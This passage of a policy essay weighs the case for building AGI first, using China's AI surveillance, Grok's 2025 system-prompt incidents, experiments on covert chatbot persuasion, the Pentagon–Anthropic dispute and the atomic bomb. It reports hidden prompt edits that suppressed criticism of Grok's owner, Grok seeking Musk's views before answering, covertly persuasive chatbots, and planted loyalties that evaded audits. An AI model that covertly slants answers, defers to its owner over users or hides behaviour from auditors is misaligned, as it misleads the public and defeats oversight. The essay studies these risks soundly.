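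Censorship in China can also affect models built elsewhere, because those models learn partly from text that the Chinese state has shaped. This can happen even if the developer disagrees with Beijing or doesn't know about it. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, reports that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably when users ask in Chinese than in English.

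The Chinese government presents AI policing as a public service. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety and points to a 12.8% fall in criminal cases in 2025. Without a comparison group, though, this figure can't show how much AI contributed. Many residents no doubt value safer streets, and the network used to find protesters can also find thieves. But even if AI policing benefits most people, the state could still use it to repress others. Mei (2026), in *The Future of China’s Internal Security Apparatus*, finds that the Chinese Communist Party increasingly relies on AI to manage threats to its rule, and warns that this may create new vulnerabilities for the party.

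### Do democracies use the same tools differently?

Democracies buy surveillance AI too. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the *AI-tocracy* team, covers 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Mature democracies, which score at least 7 on a standard scale of democracy that runs to 10, signed about 18 import deals each on average, while autocracies and weak democracies signed between eight and nine.

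Autocracies and weak democracies were poorer than mature democracies and imported fewer advanced technologies overall, but surveillance AI made up a larger share of those imports, and they favoured Chinese suppliers. They were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest. Mature democracies had unrest as well, but did not respond by importing Chinese surveillance technology.

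Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections fall, on an index that includes whether the opposition can run and whether the media are biased. Mature democracies that bought it showed no consistent decline. Beraja and colleagues think a government seeking more control may buy surveillance AI and weaken elections as parts of the same effort, so they don't claim that the technology caused the decline. They found a similar, though less certain, decline where autocracies and weak democracies bought from the United States, so the buyer's institutions seem to matter more than the seller's.

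This comparison is the best available, but it can't establish that mature democracies use the tools well. It records purchases but not how the tools are used, and it leaves out technology that a country buys from its own firms, which matters most for the United States. Elections can also stay fair while police misuse a camera system. That part of the analysis included only 45 mature democracies, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

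Democracies also misuse AI. Ryan and colleagues mention racial profiling by predictive policing software and wrongful demands for repayment by automated welfare systems. They attribute such harms mostly to neglect, whereas in China the government intends the control. Intent affects whether harms are corrected, though it matters less to someone whom a machine has wrongly accused. In a democracy, a court, a newspaper or an opposition party can expose an unintended error and sometimes force the government to stop. In China, the party controls the courts and wants the system to work as it does.

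### Premise 2 for states

Premise 2 is well supported for authoritarian states. Local police in China bought AI in response to unrest, the AI probably made later unrest less likely, and the authorities started using language models soon after good ones became available. A government with this record would very probably use AGI in the same way, whether or not it intends to build AGI first, so *h* in the earlier inequality should be high.

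But most of the people whom this surveillance harms live in China, and another country would not free them by building AGI first. China already has the cameras, the databases and capable models of its own. To protect people in China, the winner would have to use its lead to change how China is governed, which is far more dangerous than winning a race. The case for building first is stronger if China would use AGI against people abroad, but the evidence for that is thinner. Ryan and colleagues report that China is seeking to use its minority-language monitoring in countries along the Belt and Road, its overseas investment programme. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that misused Anthropic's Claude models until the company disrupted it. America's lead in AI did not prevent the operation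 from using an American model, although Anthropic could intervene because it controlled the model.

The comparison also gives some support to premise 3, because mature democracies have so far bought surveillance AI without the pattern of unrest and institutional decline seen elsewhere. This difference depends on their institutions, which can weaken. A mature democracy that became a weak one would join a group of countries whose governments buy these tools when people protest, and it would keep whatever AI it had already built. Domestic surveillance law, which became an issue between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026, is one of the restraints that would have to hold.

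## Grok: an owner's control over a widely used chatbot

A company has no police force, but its chatbot may answer the questions of millions of people every day. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and competes with it through xAI (now SpaceXAI). xAI's chatbot, Grok, also replies in public on X, the social network Musk owns. Grok's political answers went visibly wrong several times in 2025. These episodes bear on premise 2 as it applies to companies, namely whether a private owner would use AI against the public and how much the attempt would achieve.

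### How an owner can change the answers

The quickest way for an owner to change a chatbot's answers is to edit its system prompt, the instructions that the company places before every conversation. The model processes these instructions together with the user's question, so one new sentence can affect every later answer, and users normally don't see it. The owner can also train the model further, rewarding the answers it prefers until the model produces them without any instruction. Training takes longer and costs more, but it adds no instruction to the prompt that someone could find and publish.

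Even a small edit to a chatbot's instructions can measurably change how people perceive its politics. In research published by the Hoover Institution, people made 180,126 comparisons of chatbot answers to thirty political prompts. Even Democrats thought nearly all the leading models leaned left, and a short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived lean.

### Four incidents in 2025

In February, Grok's system prompt briefly included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI let users see Grok's prompts at the time, and a user of X posted screenshots of the instruction, as VentureBeat reported. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that xAI removed it once people pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point", according to Fortune (2025).

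The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to people on X. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). One user asked why, and Grok answered that its creators had instructed it to address the subject. SpaceDaily, which reported that exchange, adds that Musk himself had accused South Africa's leaders of pushing for such a genocide.

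xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". Its statement, which Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes, admits that whoever made the change got around the company's review process for prompts. xAI promised additional checks, a monitoring team on duty day and night, and publication of Grok's system prompts.

The antisemitic posts in July had a more complicated origin. xAI had already deliberately told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. Late on 7 July, a separate software update brought back some old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic replies for 16 hours, according to Maginative. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said the old code had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users,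 according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI's explanation quoted an instruction telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison looked for this line in the prompts that xAI had been publishing since May and couldn't find it. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, blames the fact that xAI updated the public copy by hand. Two months after the company promised openness, the public record was missing an instruction that mattered.

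xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison reproduced the behaviour at his first attempt, but thought it was probably unintended, as Edwards (2025) reports in *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views*. xAI's account agrees with him. When someone asked Grok what it thought, the model inferred that it should match its company or its owner, and searched for their positions. The company had changed the system prompt by 15 July, says The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). If this account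 is right, nobody had to order the model to defer to Musk.

### What 2026 added

In March 2026, Musk and xAI promoted Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" AI, according to *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026). After the July posts, Musk had written that he spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay in Hall's newsletter about his research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, reports that Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025.

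In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 congressional and governors' races, three times each, and told them not to hedge. When the models chose a major-party candidate, Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time and GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok picked the Republican even in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts. Grok's searches often returned conservative sources, including a Christian voter guide in 39% of answers.

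This doesn't show that Musk ordered Grok to favour Republicans. GPT's answers were even more one-sided, although OpenAI says that ChatGPT should have no political bias. The result also depends on the setting. Convovo used the interface for software developers, and the consumer apps refused the same question. According to a Taiwanese report, *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), when Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Each request to Grok in the main test also carried about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of words) of text that the researchers had not written and could not read. This text may only have been instructions for using search, but outsiders can't check.

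### Misuse, error and commercial harm

Of the four incidents, the February instruction comes closest to deliberate use against the public, because it would have hidden criticism of the owner and the president from people who asked about it. The May change was also deliberate. The only account of who was responsible for either comes from xAI, which blames employees acting alone. If that is true, the owner did not misuse Grok in these two cases, but a single employee could change what it told the public, and an owner would meet less resistance doing the same.

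The July posts look like an error, since they embarrassed the company days before a major release. The search for Musk's views was probably also an error, though it favoured him. Davidson uses Musk changing Grok's instructions as an example of a leader seeking more influence. That example therefore fits the tuning Musk has discussed openly better than it fits the incidents in February and May.

Ordinary commercial harm can be worse for its victims than any of this. Around the end of 2025, Grok produced images that undressed real people, including children, without their consent. Masnick and Bode write on Techdirt that Musk at first played along with the trend, then later warned that people who used Grok this way would face consequences. Victims have sued the company. The company got attention by selling a harmful product, but it did not gain power over the public, and courts have long experience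 with harmful products.

### How far a chatbot can move opinion

An owner's control over a chatbot matters politically only if its answers change what people think or do, and in conversations meant to persuade, they can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy questions and were paid to prepare. The AI still moved people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by just under 7 pence.

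The AI's advantage came from the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only matched the debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had misled them. An owner willing to mislead people would find this useful. But the shift in opinion faded from 12.9 points right after a conversation with AI to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

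These participants had agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas the podcast in May 2025 had only asked for baseball statistics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what an owner could do in secret. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

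Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is not statistically distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

The covert chatbot had less effect partly because it had fewer chances to make its arguments. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who received at least one of its arguments by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation,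 so a passing remark evidently persuades much less than a sustained case.

The contrast may make covert persuasion look weaker than it is. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it had time to fade. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to speak favourably of it. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, with 0.10 remaining three weeks later. So a hidden instruction can shift opinion if the user is already talking about the subject. The experiment changed only the system prompt, but a company could also train its model to persuade.

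If half of a country's voters used the same chatbot and it shifted their vote by one percentage point, the total vote would move by half a point. That is enough to decide a very close election, but far from enough to make the chatbot's owner safe from the voters.

A dominant supplier could also influence a campaign without needing to hide it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides rely on the same models, the companies behind them can decide which positions the models will argue for. A company could deprive one side of its best means of persuasion without trying to persuade voters itself.

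### Whether users would notice

Users exposed all four problems in 2025, but these were unusually easy to find because Grok's prompts and searches were visible, many of its replies were public, and the changes were crude. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google did not publish their system prompts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), so a line like the one in Grok's prompt in February would have been harder to find in ChatGPT or Gemini.

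Competition lets dissatisfied users leave. People in the covert group of Velez's experiment rated the chatbot as more biased than other users did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it just as much, and they didn't use it measurably less during the eight weeks. They were paid for regular use, so we can't tell from the study whether they would otherwise have switched.

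Rivals are a weaker check if one of them has most of the audience. The marketing firm Evertune found in August 2026 that 70 to 85% of people asking chatbots about the American parties or the midterm elections did so on ChatGPT. A government could also push all the competitors in the same direction. Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that President Trump signed an order saying AI models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and that Democrats feared it would tilt the models to the right.

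Regular outside tests would help, because a chatbot can persuade people only by producing text that others can examine. Testers could ask it the same questions every week and look for changes, as Velez and colleagues suggest. This would catch an instruction that affects everyone. It would work less well against a model that slants its answers only for certain users, for the same reason that auditors mostly missed the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted.

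Opportunities for influence may also grow. Only 8% of Americans use chatbots for election information, according to a Pew survey that Сизов (2026) cites in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, a Ukrainian report. But The New Republic describes a Californian who gave Claude his ballot, which listed 61 candidates for governor, and asked which of them fitted his values. He asked for advice directly, whereas the covert chatbot in the experiment had to wait for an opportunity to influence people.

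### What Grok implies for building first

Premise 2 has less support for companies than for authoritarian states. Grok's owner has political aims and the means to pursue them through the chatbot. But the incidents of 2025 were not a sustained, concealed campaign, and the best experiment suggests that such a campaign would have achieved little. This evidence concerns chatbots that people can stop using, whereas an AGI that ran a company's factories or a ministry's offices would give its owner power over people who never used it.

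The case also bears on premise 3. Musk presents Grok as the honest alternative to competitors with a liberal bias, which is a small-scale version of the argument for building AGI first. But when Convovo forced the two models to choose, Grok turned out to be a second partisan adviser for voters instead of a neutral one. Someone who consults both at least learns that they disagree, but most people probably ask only one.

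## The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude

A company that builds AGI is subject to a government that may want to use the AI in ways the company forbids. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on the use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused and the government penalised it, so the dispute tests whether a private company can refuse a state.

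Much of the correspondence is public because Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed the events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

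That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that better models might remove. It objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and better models would make that problem worse.

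On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

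Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. He formalised the designation on 3 March. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the designation publicly, according to AFP's *Anthropic takes Trump administration to court over Pentagon row* (2026).

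The ban on doing business with Anthropic threatened the company far more than losing the agreement did. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns, and it estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order such a boycott, but the order stood for four weeks until Lin suspended it on 26 March. A company with less money or fewer other customers might have given in before a court suspended the order.

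### What other developers accepted

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. After criticism, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would modify the contract so that its models would not be used for "domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals", AFP reported. Caitlin Kalinowski, a manager in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned because the company had announced the deal before defining the guardrails. Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

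If the Pentagon agreed to Altman's change, it could accept at least one written limit from a supplier. The limit may still be narrower than Anthropic's, because Altman's phrase doesn't specify whether "surveillance" includes analysing records the government has bought, which is where American law protects people least.

Hegseth's January order applies to any contract for AI services, so Google and xAI would also have to accept "any lawful use" to sell those services to the department. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But some employees of two of those vendors, OpenAI and Google, shared the concerns and signed a brief, as individuals, supporting Anthropic, according to the court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

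The paper on AI-enabled coups recommends buying military AI from several suppliers as a safeguard. In this dispute, having several suppliers helped the government do without the one that refused, so suppliers can restrain a government only if they all refuse the same uses.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to letting a supplier decide which uses to allow. Voters elect the president and Congress, but not Amodei. A company that forbids one lawful use might later forbid another, perhaps during a war. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty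 for the people who depend on its product.

The government also pointed to Claude's refusal of some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and to an Anthropic executive's questioning of the use of Claude in a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, says its leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. An officer under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer. Government lawyers added that AI models are too large and opaque to evaluate like physical hardware, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*. The department therefore has to trust the developer of any model it can't fully inspect.

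Anthropic had answers to most of this. The health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The telephone call was an offer to make exceptions to otherwise absolute bans. These answers are good evidence that Anthropic was not planning sabotage, but they don't settle who should decide, because even an honest, helpful supplier may have no right to limit a lawful order.

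The Pentagon's refusal to sign the bans doesn't show that it was planning mass surveillance, since it might have refused any supplier's conditions on principle. But a statement of intent binds future officials much less than a contract does. If the Pentagon promises only to obey the law, the public's protection depends on what the law forbids.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had invoked two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 27 August, Lin ruled on the first statute. It defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this refers to covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

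The government first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Replacing it requires a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government then dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future model.

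Lin also concluded that the official reasons were a pretext. On 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the designation, Michael wrote the memorandum justifying it. The department's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide the risk assessment, but Michael provided it while he was negotiating with the company. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth Amendment by denying the company notice and a hearing. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

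On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This designation rests on a 2018 law whose list of dangerous acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that to manipulate something can mean to operate or control it skilfully, with no bad motive. On this reading, what matters is Anthropic's conduct, regardless of its reasons.

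According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the court's majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. In its view, Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

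Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. At the May hearing, she had said that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She argued in the dissent that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who carry out subversive acts "through deceptive means". She wrote that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department thinks unreasonable is certain to manipulate the product. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic, quotes her at length and raises the same concern.

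The wording partly supports the majority, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one act on the list. But Henderson's reading better fits the purpose of a supply-chain law. Software licences nearly always restrict what a customer may do, and it would be strange if Congress had meant to treat an openly stated restriction like a hidden defect.

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes differ, but they also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin reviewed both the formal designation and the public orders of 27 February, which contain the strongest evidence of retaliation, including Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance". The appeals court reviewed the exclusion under the 2018 law and gave the department more deference on national security.

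On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

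Even a complete victory would give Anthropic only limited control over how the Pentagon uses AI. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. The courts can protect a company from punishment for refusing, but they can't make the government apply that company's limits to another supplier's AI. Neither case resolved whether the uses Anthropic wanted to forbid would be legal.

### What the government can buy

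How much American law protects personal data depends partly on how the government gets it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's long-term location history. But apps and websites collect similar information, and data brokers sell it. Federal agencies have argued that they don't need a warrant to buy what any other customer could buy.

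This gap existed before AI. A purchased database might record the movements of millions of people, but analysts could study only a few of them closely. A language model could combine location records with purchases, browsing and public posts to write a profile of each person in the database, without anyone having to break into a phone or ask a judge for permission.

That is why "any lawful use" was such a large concession to ask for. A supplier that accepts the phrase agrees to bulk analysis of purchased data if that analysis is lawful. If Congress prohibited the practice, the phrase would not cover it, and no company would have to refuse.

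The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that privacy should depend on legislation rather than a company's goodwill. A company can change its policy, get new owners or lose the contract to a competitor. The foundation and the Pentagon agree that a company's terms of service shouldn't determine how the state may treat its citizens, but they disagree about whether existing law is adequate for that purpose.

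A statute has weaknesses too. Congress is slow, officials can interpret a law in secret, and somebody has to discover a violation before a court can stop it. But unlike Anthropic's contract, a statute would apply to every supplier.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes four changes to protect civil liberties. One would close the legal gap that lets agencies buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. By itself, this change would not stop them from using AI to analyse information that people have published or data that the government already holds.

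Amodei would also ban fully autonomous weapons within the United States, including in law enforcement. He accepts that democracies may need such weapons against foreign enemies, so his company's refusal in February did not rule out ever helping to build them. His third proposal is that the weapons still allowed, and especially the systems that coordinate them, should respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly obeying commands. A court or legal review panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate authority.

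These rules are meant to make up for some of the protection a country loses when machines replace soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. An off switch works only if its holder learns about the abuse in time and the machine still responds to it. Training a weapon to recognise legitimate authority is harder, because in a constitutional crisis people disagree about who has that authority.

The fourth proposal would give anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use in that action. This would help a small business facing a regulator that has an AI lawyer, but it would do little for someone under secret surveillance, who doesn't know there is anything to contest.

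Amodei has a commercial interest in being trusted with powerful AI, but his proposals would restrict his competitors and his government whether or not anyone trusts him. He writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or companies, and that both need checks. Most of his proposals need legislation, and the government they would restrain has a large say in whether it passes.

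### Intentions and control

Anthropic passed a test in premise 3 by keeping its promise not to allow certain uses of Claude, even though doing so endangered billions of dollars of revenue. This shows that companies do not always break such promises for money.

But keeping the promise protected the public less than it might seem. Before the dispute, the two bans on military use were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not have detected a violation itself. Once a developer has delivered a model, its only remaining restraint is what it trained the model to refuse. The appeals court has now treated such restrictions as part of the case for excluding Anthropic. A developer that wants military contracts therefore has a reason to train its models to refuse less.

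The case also changes how to estimate *u*, the chance in the earlier inequality that the well-intentioned builder's AGI is gravely misused. For a company, *u* must include misuse by any government that can take control of the AGI or compel the company to supply it. Suppose the founders would never misuse it, but their government can always get it and has a 0.1 probability of misusing it. Then *u* is 0.1, the same as if the government had built the AGI itself. The founders' intentions lower the risk only to the extent that the founders can keep the government from getting unrestricted use.

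Premise 4, that building AGI ourselves makes us more likely to hold it first, has a similar problem. The company that trains an AGI may not decide how it is used. Hegseth threatened to compel the supply of Claude even though it had several competitors. A government would have much more reason to do so if one company had an AGI that nobody else could match.

Having a frontier model gave Anthropic some influence over the terms on which the state uses AI, which is an argument for building first. The government kept talking to Anthropic after calling it a threat, because it wanted access to Mythos. A company with a weaker model would have had no such leverage, and few people would have noticed its objections.

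The extent of that influence depends on the government's alternatives. As long as other developers sell comparable models, the government can replace a company that refuses. If every developer refused the same uses, the government would have to give way, build the AI itself or compel a company to supply it. Compulsion would raise legal questions that these cases did not settle, because Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead of carrying out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

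## The atomic bomb: building it before Germany

Unlike Anthropic, which had a working model to bargain with when the Pentagon made its demands, the physicists who proposed the American atomic bomb had only an idea and needed the government's money to find out whether it would work. Their project is the best-known case of well-intentioned people building a weapon so that a worse power would not have it first. Historians have since been able to compare what the builders believed about Germany with what Germany was doing.

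### Szilard's reasoning

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin when the Nazis took power, conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin, and Szilard realised that uranium might sustain such a reaction and make a bomb possible. At first he tried to keep this knowledge from spreading by asking physicists in the United States and Europe, in early 1939, not to publish their results on fission, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. By the end of April, the chemist Paul Harteck and other German scientists were telling the German Army about a possible new explosive, and by August the army had a research programme, according to The New York Review of Books.

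Secrecy had failed because it needed every laboratory to agree, so Szilard turned to the American government. He drafted a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, telling President Roosevelt that research on chain reactions might lead to powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium (Department of Energy, *August 2, 1939*). An adviser delivered the letter on 11 October, and Roosevelt set up a committee and gave it $6,000. The full industrial effort began only two years later, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

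Nobody doubted that Hitler would use an atomic bomb, but it was uncertain whether he would get one. Germany had discovered fission, it still had Werner Heisenberg, and many of the émigrés believed it might be two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that German atomic bombs might fall in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. Compton's fear seems to have been genuine, but it also supported his request to speed up his programme.

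### What the Germans were doing

Until 1942 the fear that Germany would build a bomb first was reasonable, because Germany and the United States were in similar positions. Then the Americans moved from research to production, while the Germans concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort that was beyond their means, and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. After that the Germans had only a modest reactor project, which had not produced a working reactor by the end of the war.

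The historian Mark Walker found that Nazi officials and German scientists both thought a bomb would come too late for a war they expected to win quickly. He found no conspiracy among the scientists to keep it from Hitler. In 1945 the Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded them. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) reports that most historians thought the transcripts confirmed Walker's account. After the news of Hiroshima, one of the ten, Karl Wirtz, said that all would have been well "if we had started properly in 1939 and gone all out", which implies that Germany could have built a bomb.

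Wirtz's remark is weak evidence because the men at Farm Hall were explaining a failure to each other, and only a selection of their conversations survives, mostly in English translation. The American Manhattan Project eventually employed more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion. Germany would have needed comparable resources while fighting the Soviet Union and under heavy bombing. A German bomb before 1945 was therefore unlikely, but nobody in Chicago or London could have known in 1941 how officials in Berlin would decide.

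The German decision rested partly on the belief that nobody else would succeed either. If Roosevelt had announced that he was racing for a bomb, Hitler's government might have judged the effort worthwhile. Companies and governments that want to build AGI first usually announce that goal.

### When the reason for the project disappeared

British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no progress. Its agents could easily account for Heisenberg's movements, and they saw no sign of factories on the necessary scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while there were reports he couldn't explain. Other leaders were already less worried. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress in February that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but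 by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

Stronger evidence came from the Alsos mission, a group of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies through Europe. In November 1944 they captured the papers of German physicists at Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). Groves apparently wasn't fully convinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their equipment in the spring of 1945.

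The possibility of a German bomb had been enough to start the project, but Groves wanted near certainty that Germany wasn't building one before he would give up that reason for it. Wellerstein writes that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because the prospect of a German bomb could justify almost anything. Anyone who builds AGI for fear of a rival will also find it hard to prove that the rival has no secret project.

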